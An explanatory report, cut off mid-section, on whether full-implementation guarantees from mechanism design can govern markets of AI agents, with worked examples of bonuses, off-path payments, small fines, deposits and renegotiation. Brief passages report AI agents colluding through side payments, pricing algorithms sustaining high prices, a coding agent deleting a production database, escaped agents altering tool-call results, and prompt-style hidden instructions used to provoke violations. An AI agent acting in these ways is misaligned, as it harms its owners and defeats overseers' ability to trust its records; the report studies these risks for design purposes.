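# Can unique-implementation guarantees govern markets and protocols of interacting AI agents?

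## What does full implementation promise, and why would a market of AI agents need it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that starts from a desired outcome and works back to the rules that would produce it. An auctioneer may want an asset to go to the bidder who values it most. A government may want to build a bridge only if its users would value it at more than it costs. Neither can order the right outcome, because it depends on facts known to other people, who have their own aims. The designer therefore writes rules under which the actions of self-interested participants reveal enough to reach that outcome.

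Full implementation is a strict standard in that field, requiring rules to give the wanted result in every stable pattern of behaviour they allow. The more common standard requires only one such pattern and leaves open whether the participants will find it. Economists have studied the difference since the 1970s with people and firms in mind. It now also applies to AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, as companies build them to buy, sell and bargain with one another.

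### Mechanisms, target rules and equilibria

A *mechanism* is a set of rules, such as an auction, a voting procedure or a building contract, that turns participants' messages or actions into outcomes and payments. The *designer* is whoever sets the rules, such as a platform, the author of a protocol or a regulator. The *agent* is the AI system that acts in the mechanism, and the *owner* is the person or firm it acts for. A *target rule* (called a "social choice function" in the literature) specifies the outcome the designer wants for each possible state of the participants' preferences.

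In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) combines these ideas in an example small enough to check by hand. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Both care little about the future in state 1 and a great deal in state 2, so their rankings of the fuels change with the state.

| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
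| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

The authority wants a fuel that Alice and Bob both rank first or second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. Asking them doesn't work, because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and will always report state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas in both and will always report state 1. If the authority tosses a coin when their reports conflict, it gets the right fuel half the time.

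In Maskin's working mechanism, Alice picks Top or Bottom and Bob simultaneously picks Left or Right. Their choices together determine the fuel, and the rules don't refer to the state.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because it gets him oil instead of coal if she plays Top and nuclear instead of gas if she plays Bottom. A strategy that is best whatever the others do is a *dominant strategy*. Alice expects Left and prefers oil to nuclear, so she plays Top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is dominant for Alice, Bob responds with Right, and the outcome is gas. The authority gets its target in both states without learning which one it is in.

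Each of these pairs of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. Unless labeled otherwise, "equilibrium" means Nash equilibrium. The game has exactly one equilibrium in each state, so the authority can count on the result.

Not every target rule admits such a mechanism. Maskin proved the central theorem in 1977 and published it two decades later in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). It gives one condition that the rule must meet, called *monotonicity*. If an outcome is a target in one state, and it falls in nobody's ranking relative to any alternative when the state changes, then it must be a target in the new state too. Nobody has gained a reason to deviate, so the choices that led to the outcome in the old state are still an equilibrium in the new one. Monotonicity is also sufficient if there are at least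 three participants and the rule satisfies *no veto power*, which means that it selects any outcome that all participants, or all but one, rank first. The third participant helps because, as Maskin points out, a designer facing two people who contradict each other cannot tell which of them deviated, whereas a designer facing three can identify the one who disagrees with the other two.

### Partial and full implementation

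In state θ, a mechanism's equilibria produce the set of outcomes E(θ), and the target outcome is f(θ). *Partial implementation* means that in every state at least one equilibrium produces the target, so f(θ) ∈ E(θ). *Full implementation* means that in every state an equilibrium exists and every equilibrium produces the target, so E(θ) = {f(θ)}. *Unique implementation* is full implementation with only one equilibrium in each state.

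*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026), a survey from the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes two ways to score a set of rules, by the best result among the participants' equilibria or by the worst. Scoring by the best corresponds to partial implementation. Soviet and Russian control theorists who took this approach assumed that a participant who is indifferent between actions picks the one the designer prefers, which they called the "benevolence hypothesis". Scoring by the worst leads to requirements like those of full implementation.

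Much good work, including recent work on the kind of market this report concerns, stops at partial implementation, which counts an outcome as attainable if at least one equilibrium supports it. Vaccari (2026), in *Market tallies*, studies a market where only each seller knows how good their item is, and only each buyer knows how much quality matters to them. A registry or an auditor publishes a certified count of the traders of each type, and trade goes ahead only if the traders' own reports match it. A single false report breaks the match and cancels the trade, so honesty is an equilibrium. But two false reports that offset each other still match the count, and Vaccari notes that the check does not rule out other, inefficient equilibria. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), a general framework for setting rules for AI agents over time, also adopts partial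 implementation.

This practice can be defended if the designer can tell everyone which equilibrium to play and everyone expects the others to listen, because one good equilibrium is then enough. When that expectation fails, having one good equilibrium no longer guarantees a good outcome.

### Three agents and a shared checking service

Suppose three AI agents, A, B and C, work for different owners, and each can join a service whose members check one another's output for errors. Joining gives an agent a payoff of 3 for each other member, minus 4, and staying out gives it 0.

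| Other agents that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0 |
| one | −1 | 0 |
| two | 2 | 0 |

If all three agents join, each gets 2, the total surplus is 6, and nobody gains by leaving, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to join, since each agent then gets 0 and would lose 4 by joining alone. In a third equilibrium, each agent joins with probability two-thirds and has an expected gain of zero. A designer who wants everyone to join already has partial implementation without paying anything, but she has no assurance that everyone will join.

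She can get that assurance by offering bonuses for joining, which she pays regardless of what the other agents do. Suppose she offers A a bonus of 4.01, B 1.01, and C nothing.

A now gains 4.01 − 4 = 0.01 from joining even if no one else does, and more if others join. Staying out is therefore worse for A whatever the others do, so we can delete that strategy. B, knowing that A will join, gets at least 3 − 4 + 1.01 = 0.01 from joining, so we can delete staying out for B too. C then knows that both A and B will join, and gets 2 from joining without a bonus. Only "all join" is left. Repeatedly deleting strategies that are worse than some other strategy against everything still possible is called *iterated strict dominance*. When it leaves a single combination of strategies, that combination is the only equilibrium. Here, it rules out both the equilibrium where no one joins and the one where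 agents randomise.

The bonuses total about 5, compared with a surplus of 6, and no cheaper scheme of this type works. Some agent must receive more than 4 to be willing to join first, or there will still be an equilibrium in which nobody joins. A second agent must receive more than 1, or the first could remain the only member.

Giving all three agents the same bonus would cost far more, because each bonus would have to exceed 4 and the total would exceed 12, twice what the service is worth. The saving comes from treating identical agents differently. A ends with 6.01, B with 3.01 and C with 2. Economists call such schemes "divide and conquer", and the owner of an agent in C's position may well ask why it was placed last.

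Ordinary incentive schemes can also have both a good and a bad equilibrium. Novikov discusses a well-known group penalty for teams, under which every member receives the agreed pay if the joint result reaches a set level and nobody is paid otherwise. It is an equilibrium for everyone to make full effort, but in general it is also an equilibrium for nobody to make any, since one hard worker cannot reach the level alone. Subsidies can remove the bad equilibrium in coordination problems even when payoffs are not public. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) studies a case in which each participant's gain from taking part depends on its private type. For any set of subsidies, iterated dominance leaves exactly one combination of strategies, in which each participant takes part once its type passes a certain cut-off. The designer can then choose the cut-offs she wants and work out the one subsidy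 scheme that produces them.

A mechanism can sometimes guarantee a unique outcome without outside money. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) describes a mechanism for two participants. The first sets a price for each option, with the prices adding up to zero, and the second picks an option and pays the first that option's price. Suppose they are choosing between a morning and an evening delivery slot. The first participant values the morning at 10 and the evening at 0, while the second values the morning at 0 and the evening at 6. The first does best with prices that leave the second exactly indifferent: −3 for the morning (the first pays the second) and 3 for the evening. The second then gets 3 either way, while the first gets 7 from the morning and only 3 from the evening. If the second leaned towards the evening, the first would offer slightly more for choosing the morning. The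 only equilibrium outcome is therefore the morning slot, which is worth 10 to the pair, compared with 6 for the evening. This result requires each participant to know the other's preferences. It also relies on a more demanding kind of equilibrium, called "subgame-perfect", in which every move has to be best at the point where the participant makes it.

### Where AI agents already trade, and why a bad equilibrium could last

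People also face problems like the one in the joining example all the time, and they mostly manage by talking, copying their neighbours, or following long-standing customs. Markets of AI agents, which already exist, may be less able to rely on these methods.

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a small classified-ads market among its staff, which it describes in *Project Deal* (2026). Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would sell and buy, and each employee then had a Claude agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in plain language without asking their owners for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees swapped the actual goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

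*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which up to 100 customers' agents search for, question and pay up to 300 businesses' agents. When the system gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the highest attainable total benefit to consumers. They did worse with ordinary search, and worse still when it returned longer lists of results. Companies are also building commercial infrastructure for agents. Bansal and colleagues list Google's protocols for messages and payments between agents. Google developed the payments protocol with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

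Other researchers have tried to anticipate deployments. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, expects a vast agent economy, closely tied to the human one, to form by accident unless somebody designs it deliberately. It suggests, among other things, an auction for shared resources such as computing power, in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a virtual currency. The aim is that no user should prefer another's bundle to their own, which is a target rule in the sense above. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys the subject for economists, with agents as shoppers, price-setters and bargainers, and questions whether equilibrium predictions made for people apply to AI agents. Hadfield and Koh worry that even slight differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large in equilibrium.

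The first reason to care about every equilibrium, and not just the best one, is speed. People stuck in a bad pattern can notice and regroup. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so a human often cannot intervene as events unfold. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that many researchers blame on automated trading programs much simpler than today's agents. Having many agents also makes recovery harder. Three owners can settle the checking service over the phone, but a large population of agents belongs to many owners, possibly none of whom can see the state of the whole system.

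A designer also can't assume that owners will complain. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of its market in which some employees had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Employees rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, 4.05 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The price gap came from unequal skill, not multiple equilibria, but a poor outcome might last longer when, as in this market, the people who do worse don't know it.

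Another question is whether AI agents can rely on custom to choose among equilibria. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,535 formal games, six models averaged 0.44 on a measure of equilibrium play and 0.62 on a measure of choosing what is best for the group. One of the games is Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. Each would rather go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so the players need some way to settle who swerves. People usually do this by talking, but letting the models exchange messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and letting them sign contracts raised it to 38%, because a model that learned the other would swerve often went straight.

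AI agents share habits, but nobody chose them for their effects. Bansal and colleagues found that every model they tested accepted the first proposal it received in 60 to 100% of cases, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a good one. In such a market, a business gains more by spending on quick responses than on its product. A habit shared by all the buyers therefore led to a bad outcome, though the models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

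Agents built on the same model may have less need for full implementation, because they may find it easy to guess what their counterparts will do. The version of Project Deal that counted, with Claude Opus on every side, went smoothly, and Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that agents will work better with others of their own type. A market of near-copies might therefore settle on the good equilibrium without a guarantee, but agents on an open platform won't necessarily be near-copies. Neither Project Deal nor Magentic Marketplace found a market stuck in a worse equilibrium while a better one was available. The evidence for this danger comes from theory, small games and an analogy with automated trading. That is reason enough to want a guarantee when the stakes are high, but perhaps not to give up five-sixths of the surplus for one in every market.

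### What the guarantee assumes

"All join" was the only possible outcome in the example because of several assumptions, six of which become doubtful when the participants are AI agents.

The payments have to be credible. A joins because it believes that the 4.01 will arrive, and B joins because it believes that A believes this. The bonuses above come due in ordinary play, but many cheaper schemes rely on *off-path payments*, which are fines or rewards that the designer promises for events that do not occur if everyone plays the intended equilibrium. Ordinary play therefore never shows whether she could honour them. Courts may not help much, since legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist, according to Anthropic.

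The designer also has to know what the agents want. Suppose B's cost of joining is really 4.5. With only A in the service, B now gets 3 − 4.5 + 1.01 = −0.49 and stays out, C stays out too, and the designer pays A 4.01 for joining alone. "All join" is still an equilibrium but no longer the only one, so a small error about one agent has turned full implementation back into partial implementation. For AI agents the error may not be small. Hadfield and Koh write that, although these systems are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing", and *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) starts from the same premise, that an AI system's preferences emerge from training and are often opaque.

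Someone must be able to work out the equilibria. A need not think about the others, but B has to see that A will join, and C has to see that B has seen this. The number of such steps an agent carries out is its *depth of reasoning*, or level k, and a longer chain of members requires more of it. The designer's task is harder than the agents'. For partial implementation she only has to show that one good equilibrium exists, but for full implementation she has to rule out every bad one, in games that may be too large to search.

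The definition of equilibrium above covers only one agent deviating at a time, so the guarantee assumes that agents do not collude. The checking service is safe from collusion because "all join" gives each agent the highest payoff it can get under any combination of choices. In an auction, however, bidders can all gain by jointly holding their bids down. AI agents may also be able to reach agreements in ways that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that read one another's source code and choose their actions based on it.

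The example assumes that the three agents play only once. If they meet every week, C can threaten to stay out next week unless A hands over part of its bonus, because C's membership is worth 3 to A. Repetition lets agents reward and punish one another for past behaviour, which can bring back patterns that the one-shot rules had excluded, including the high prices that pricing algorithms have learned to sustain in experiments. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their markets were static, with no agent learning from earlier trades.

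The population is also fixed. The designer fitted the bonuses to three particular agents, and every step that brought in B and C started from A. If A's owner withdraws it and a newcomer, D, takes its place without a bonus, nobody joining is an equilibrium again, because B's bonus of 1.01 is far less than the loss of 4 that a lone member bears.

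## What do punishments and guarantees cost when they are triggered?

The bonuses that brought all three agents into the checking service cost about 5 a round, out of a surplus of 6. Most of that money went to A to cover the risk of being the only member, which never happened. A designer can give A the same protection for much less by paying only if A ends up alone.

Many full-implementation results rely on such off-path payments, which cost nothing in theory. In practice, their cost depends on how often accidents trigger them and on whether the party that owes the money can and will pay.

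### Promises that cost nothing if they work

Suppose the designer drops the bonuses and makes all three agents the same promise. An agent that joins alone gets 4.01, two that join get 1.01 each, and if all three join, none of them gets anything.

| Other agents that join | Payoff from joining | Promised payment | Total | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 4.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
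| one | −1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| two | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Joining is now a dominant strategy, so no agent has to predict what the others will do. No owner can complain that the designer put its agent last, and the designer pays nothing when all three agents join.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how little a designer needs to pay in general. Their designer is an outsider who can only promise to add to the agents' payoffs. She can't change the rules of the game, forbid an action or collect money. She assumes only that no agent uses a strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The k in the title is the most she has to pay when the agents behave as she wants.

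In one example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but sharing a provider halves each agent's payoff. The designer wants them to choose different providers. She promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make fast the dominant choice for agent 1 and slow the dominant choice for agent 2, so the agents choose different providers and she owes neither anything.

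For a combination of strategies z in a finite game, the lowest possible price is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff, x is any strategy open to it, and z₋ᵢ is what the others do under z. The bracket is what agent i would gain by being the only one to leave z, and the designer has to match that gain every time. Her promises for all other combinations can be as large as she likes, because she doesn't expect to pay them. If z is an equilibrium, nobody gains by leaving, so the price is zero. It isn't zero otherwise. If she wanted A and B in the checking service and C out of it, she would have to pay A and B 1 each to stay and C 2 to keep away, a total of 4 in every round.

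This result requires that the designer can see what each agent did, that the agents believe she will pay, and that they do what they intend to do. Suppose each agent independently fails to join with probability 0.1, because of an outage or a misread message. Two agents join with probability 0.243, which costs the designer 2.02, and one joins with probability 0.027, which costs her 4.01. Her average payment is about 0.6 a round and her largest is about 4. With a failure rate of q, the average is roughly 6q(1 − q²), which peaks at 2.3 when agents fail 58% of the time. Even this peak is less than half the cost of the fixed bonuses when everyone joins.

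The payments in this example cover almost exactly what the remaining members lose when another agent is missing, so they work like free insurance. Members have no reason to trigger them, because a member gets 2 if everyone joins and 0.01 if someone doesn't. The example with the two providers is less safe, because the agents collect 16 between them if both choose the fast provider, including the designer's 10, compared with 10 if they choose different providers. Agent 1 could pay agent 2 to go along with this, and Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos prove in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) that owners of learning agents often gain from such side payments.

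### Rewriting the rewards

*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) measures the cost of a more direct intervention, in which a designer changes the rewards in a two-player game so that a chosen pair of strategies becomes its only equilibrium. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and *Markov*, meaning that play moves between states and the players' actions affect both the current reward and the next state. The cost is the distance between the old and new rewards, and it includes changes to rewards that nobody ever collects.

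In a game with a single round, a pair of strategies is the only equilibrium if it meets three conditions. A player must do equally well by switching to any other action its strategy already uses, and strictly worse by switching to an unused action. Third, a certain matrix built from the rewards for the used actions must be invertible, which rules out other ways of mixing those actions. Both strategies must therefore use the same number of actions, so the designer cannot create a unique equilibrium in which one player always does the same thing while the other randomises between two actions.

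A small inspection game shows how much the losses from triggering punishments and guarantees can vary. An agent submits honest or faulty work, and a checker either inspects it or skips it. The table gives the agent's payoff, and the checker's payoff is the negative of that number.

| | Skip | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 |
| Cheat | 2 | −2 |

The agent is honest in every equilibrium, but the checker may inspect always or only half the time. If the designer wants the checker to inspect always, she can make it pay the agent 0.01 whenever it doesn't inspect honest work. Inspecting is then dominant for the checker, honesty is the agent's best response, and the total change is 0.01. If she wants honest work without inspection, she has to remove the 2 that the agent gets by cheating unseen, so the change must exceed 2. She also has to detect cheating that nobody inspected. The formula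 treats both changes as the same kind, but a real market may have no way to make the larger one.

Games with many states cost more to modify because Wu and colleagues require the chosen strategies to be an equilibrium from every state, including states the players never reach. They find near-optimal changes by solving a convex optimisation problem, then adding small random adjustments to make the matrix invertible. They point out that an attacker could use the same method to steer players into an equilibrium that suits the attacker.

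### Small fines need long chains of reasoning

The promises above are large compared with what is at stake. *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1992) is the best-known attempt to make do with small ones. It proves that with three or more participants, and under very weak conditions, a designer can implement any target rule "virtually", meaning with a probability as close to one as she likes. Its mechanism needs only a finite set of messages, whereas earlier ones often relied on strange devices such as a contest to name the highest integer. The sequel, *Exact Implementation* (1994), shows that a designer who can randomise can implement the target exactly, using fines as small as she chooses.

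The mechanism divides one decision into K small parts. Each agent submits a report for every part at the same time, each part settles 1/K of the outcome, and the first agent to depart from the intended report pays a fine.

Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested such a mechanism on a simple game. Two players each choose red or blue. They get 480 points each if both choose red, 240 each if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. The designer wants both to choose blue. She splits the game into K parts, each worth 1/K of these amounts, and fines the first player to choose red, going through the parts in order. If both first choose red in the same part, she fines both.

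Suppose a player who plans to choose red in part 1 switches to blue. If the other player chooses red in part 1, switching loses 480/K but avoids the fine, because the other player is now the first to choose red. If the other player chooses blue in part 1, switching gains 240/K and can't lead to a new fine. So if the fine is above 480/K, red in part 1 is worse whatever the other player does, and we can delete it. Once both players are certain to choose blue in part 1, we can delete red from part 2 by the same argument, then from part 3, and so on until the only plan left is blue in every part.

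If a decision is split into K parts and an agent could gain at most S from a different outcome on the whole decision, the fine must exceed S/K. With 100 at stake, the fine must be above 2 for 50 parts and above 10 for 10 parts. But each part adds a round of deletion, so the designer can only reduce the fine by requiring agents to reason through more steps.

The chains get very long when agents also have private information. *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (Nishimura, 2021) builds a complete mechanism of this kind for a buyer and a seller. The designer doesn't know the truth, so she first collects a preliminary report, with small incentives that make honesty strictly best, and treats any later report that contradicts it as a lie. The fine is ε⁴, where ε is a small number that keeps the extra incentives from disturbing the main trade. If ε is 0.1 and payoffs lie between −1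 and 1, the fine is 0.0001 and the stake is 2, so K must exceed 20,000. Private information raises the bound further, because a truthful seller can count on the buyer lying first only if the buyer is of a type that lies. If the rarest type has a probability of 0.1, K must exceed 200,000. Nishimura needed this mechanism for a proof, which only requires that some K works, and it is unlikely to be practical to run.

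Economists disagreed about whether even moderately long chains of reasoning would work. Glazer and Rosenthal argued in 1992 that players in the red and blue game would abandon the deletion argument and choose red, which pays both of them more. Abreu and Matsushima replied that their mechanism would do reasonably well. Sefton and Yavaş tested it on 90 students, with a fine of 90 points and the game split into 4, 8 or 12 parts. With 8 or 12 parts, all-blue is the only outcome that survives deletion, but only one choice sequence in thirty was all blue in the last seven of the 14 paid rounds. Most students chose blue three or four times and then switched to red for the rest of the sequence. With 4 parts, where the fine is too small for the argument to work, nearly everyone ended up choosing blue throughout.

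Any red in a match triggers a fine, so players were fined in at least 29 of every 30 of those late matches, although theory predicts no fines in equilibrium. The students also had little reason to regret playing red. With 12 parts, two players who both switched after four blues earned 80 points for the blues and 320 for the reds, less a fine of 90, for a total of 310. Doing what the designer wanted would have earned 240.

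A second experiment used a game in which blue was better for both players, and the mechanism did somewhat better. With 12 parts, 38% of sequences were all blue. With 8 parts, all-blue play started at 11 of 30 sequences and had vanished by the final round. AI agents may follow the argument further than students, though this would need to be measured, and each agent must also expect the others to follow it.

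In some environments, agents need far less reasoning. *Virtual Implementation in Separable Bayesian Environments Using Simple Mechanisms* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1995) identifies conditions under which two rounds of deletion are enough, with a small set of messages that doesn't grow as the approximation improves. Where those conditions hold, a designer has little reason to use a chain of fifty.

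### Errors make the fines routine

Even agents that follow the reasoning perfectly can send a wrong report. Suppose 10 agents take part, each has 100 at stake, and each report independently has a 0.001 chance of being wrong.

| Parts (K) | Fine must exceed | Chance that someone pays | Average fines per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.5% | 0.95 |
| 50 | 2 | 39% | 0.79 |
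| 500 | 0.2 | 99% | 0.20 |

With 50 parts the agents send 500 reports, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. So even when nobody tries to cheat, someone pays a fine in about 39% of runs. The average cost hardly changes between 1 part and 10, because there are ten times as many reports but each fine is one-tenth the size. It falls with more than 10 parts only because the designer fines just the first deviation. These averages are small compared with a stake of 100, so honest agents could probably accept them.

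The damage to the deterrent is more serious. An agent thinking of lying in part 50 knows that the fine won't matter if someone has already slipped in the first 49 parts. The chance that no agent, including itself, has slipped is about 61%, so a fine of 2 deters only as much as a certain fine of about 1.2. The designer needs a fine of about 3.3 to restore the argument. With 500 parts, the later fines would deter almost nothing, since an earlier slip is nearly certain.

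Waiving the fine for honest mistakes would spare honest agents, but it would also give every agent a reason to disguise its lies as mistakes. A single wrong report in fifty looks much the same whether it is a lie or a mistake.

### Agents that have nothing to lose

A fine only deters someone who can pay it. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2021), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, study mechanisms in which agents support their reports with evidence, and their main design uses fines on the scale of an agent's entire range of payoffs. The fines can be smaller if the designer randomises and there are at least three agents, but the basic mechanism assumes that agents have the money. An AI agent has only the assets its owner gives it, and the owner may give it very little. With 100 at stake, the rule above requires more than 50 parts if the agent can lose at most 2, and more than 200 if it can lose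 at most 0.50, so the mechanism requires deeper reasoning when agents have fewer assets.

Suing the owner or the company behind the agent may not recover much either. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, however much it had lost. After a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised the user a refund as a matter of goodwill.

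The usual remedy is to take the money in advance. Participants in cryptocurrency networks already lock up a deposit, and software confiscates some of it if they break the rules (*slashing*). The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that similar methods could suit AI agents, partly because agents respond less well than people to vague rules. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents could also pledge computing time, or leave their pay in escrow until someone has verified the work, but it leaves the detailed design for later.

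Hua and colleagues have built a working version. A company that provides an agent makes a checkable promise, such as "this assistant will email only people on this list", and backs it with money held in a contract on a public blockchain. The provider can't change the promise afterwards. Software records what the agent does and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the record, so that later tampering can be detected. A user who believes the agent has broken the promise files a claim and posts a bond, which the provider keeps if the claim fails. An independent verifier checks the record, and if the verifier confirms the violation, the contract pays out automatically. The contract also pays out if the provider doesn't produce a matching record within three days, so an outage can cost the provider as much as misconduct.

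On three sets of test tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the researchers changed the agents' software to record permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form, these figures rose to 79.8% and 7.4%. We can use these rates to estimate roughly how large the deposits must be. If the rates held in live use and users claimed whenever the check supported them, breaking the promise would raise the provider's chance of paying by only 57 percentage points with the original software, from 6.7% to 63.6%. The payout would have to exceed about 176 to deter a violation that gains the provider 100, or about 138 with the structured records.

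False positives also draw on the reserve. In the paper's illustration, a provider deposits 1 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and promises to pay 0.1 ETH per violation, so the reserve covers ten claims at a time. At a false-positive rate of 6.7%, a thousand honest sessions could produce 67 false claims. Any claim the reserve can't cover has to wait until the provider adds money or another claim fails. Users may also provoke violations to collect the payout, for instance by hiding instructions in the text an agent reads. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep to its policy even when provoked.

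A deposit costs money to lock up even if nobody ever claims it. At the first of those detection rates, deterring a violation that gains the provider $100,000 takes a deposit of about $176,000. At 5% interest a year, that deposit costs about $24 a day, which is trivial for a large contract but prohibitive for a job that pays $20.

A larger deposit can make cheating more attractive. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) shows that this happens when a exceeds 1 − β, where a is what each locked dollar costs its owner per period and β is the weight the owner gives to the next period relative to this one. Suppose the deposit is 100, a is 0.06 and β is 0.95. An honest owner who stays in the market gives up 6 every period, which is worth 6/0.05 = 120 today. An owner who cheats once loses the 100 but no longer gives up 6 every period, so raising the deposit increases the temptation to cheat. This is most likely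 with assets that could earn a good return elsewhere, such as digital dollars that the owner could lend out.

Forfeited deposits also punish the owner or provider rather than the agent that makes the decision. They work only if the agent takes the money into account, or if owners respond to their losses by choosing and training better agents. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system of rules for agents with different owners that relies on the owners' response and traces every agent to a responsible human. That may improve behaviour over months, but the chain of deletions in an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism works only if each agent weighs the fine as it writes its reports.

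### Punishments that nobody wants to carry out

Many mechanisms punish everyone involved when reports conflict, because the designer can't tell who lied. Once a conflict has occurred, though, the punishment helps nobody, and the parties may agree to drop it. If they foresee this, the threat doesn't deter them.

Suppose a trade between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent is worth 10, and the target rule gives 3 to the buyer and 7 to the seller. Their contract says that if their reports conflict, the trade is off and each destroys a deposit of 5. After a conflict, they would lose 10 in total under the contract, but would gain 10 in total if they cancelled it and traded anyway. If they split this improvement of 20 equally, each goes from −5 to 5. The buyer then prefers a conflict, which gets it 5, to the honest result, which gets it 3, so the punishment undermines the target rule it was meant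 to protect.

Economists call this *renegotiation*. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 1999 example by Maskin and Moore in which no contract survives renegotiation, even though trade would be efficient. Maskin and Tirole try replacing the fines with lotteries, but this works only if at least one party strictly dislikes risk, and an agent built to maximise expected profit is indifferent to it.

Banerjee and colleagues propose a solution that uses evidence. If one party can prove that the other's report is false, the contract can move money from the liar to the other party instead of destroying it. The parties then have no joint gain from cancelling the punishment, because whatever one saved, the other would lose. Banerjee and colleagues give an exact condition on what evidence each party must hold for such a contract to exist. AI agents may meet this condition more often than people do, because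 software can log what the agents saw and did, provided that they can't alter the logs. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of an attack by escaped OpenAI agents, which found that the agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

The designer can be tempted to back down too. A platform that has threatened to expel any agent that misreports may be reluctant to expel one that brings in a lot of business. Handing the deposit to an automatic contract solves this problem because the designer can no longer intervene. But she also can't intervene when the agent made an honest mistake or the verifier was wrong, so honest agents regularly lose deposits to false positives that a human manager could have corrected.

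### When an unused promise is nearly free

A defender of off-path payments can reply that these objections apply only to promises that are triggered, and that a well-designed promise never is. This reply is largely right for the checking service. If each agent fails to join 1% of the time, the conditional guarantee costs the designer an average of 0.06 a round, compared with about 5 for the fixed bonuses. She needs a reserve of 4.01 to be certain of paying, and holding it costs her 0.004 a round if the agents meet weekly and money earns 5% a year. She can see for herself who has joined, no member gains from a triggered payment, and the reserve is smaller than the surplus it protects.

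The reply is much weaker for a long chain of small fines, because the many reports that keep each fine small also make it likely that somebody pays one. It is also weak for deposits several times larger than the value of the work, because they cost money every day even if nobody claims them.

It also depends on agents failing independently. Suppose the designer runs 1,000 such services, and in each of them two of the three agents use the same AI provider. At a 1% failure rate, she pays an average of about 60 a round across all of them. If that provider goes down for a round, every service is left with one agent and she owes 4,010. A reserve equal to the average bill would cover only 14 services, and she would break the promise that agents in the other 986 had relied on. Holding the full 4,010 in reserve would cost her about 4 a week.

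## What happens when the designer does not know what the agents want?

The designer believed that joining the checking service costs each agent 4, so she promised 4.01 to any agent that ended up alone in it. She could be wrong about that cost. She could also misjudge what the agents believe about one another, which matters whenever an agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. An AI agent may also have no fixed preference for her to discover, because its preferences can change with the wording of its instructions.

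A bigger promise takes care of most misjudged costs. Wrong beliefs are harder to insure against, and unstable preferences harder still.

### Misjudged costs

The fixed bonuses in the original example failed when B's cost turned out to be 4.5. The conditional promises (4.01 to a lone member, 1.01 each to a pair, nothing to a group of three) tolerate larger errors about costs. The table shows what an agent gets from joining, including the promised payment, at two possible costs.

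| Other agents that join | Payoff if cost is 4 | Payoff if cost is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| one | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| two | 2 | 1 |

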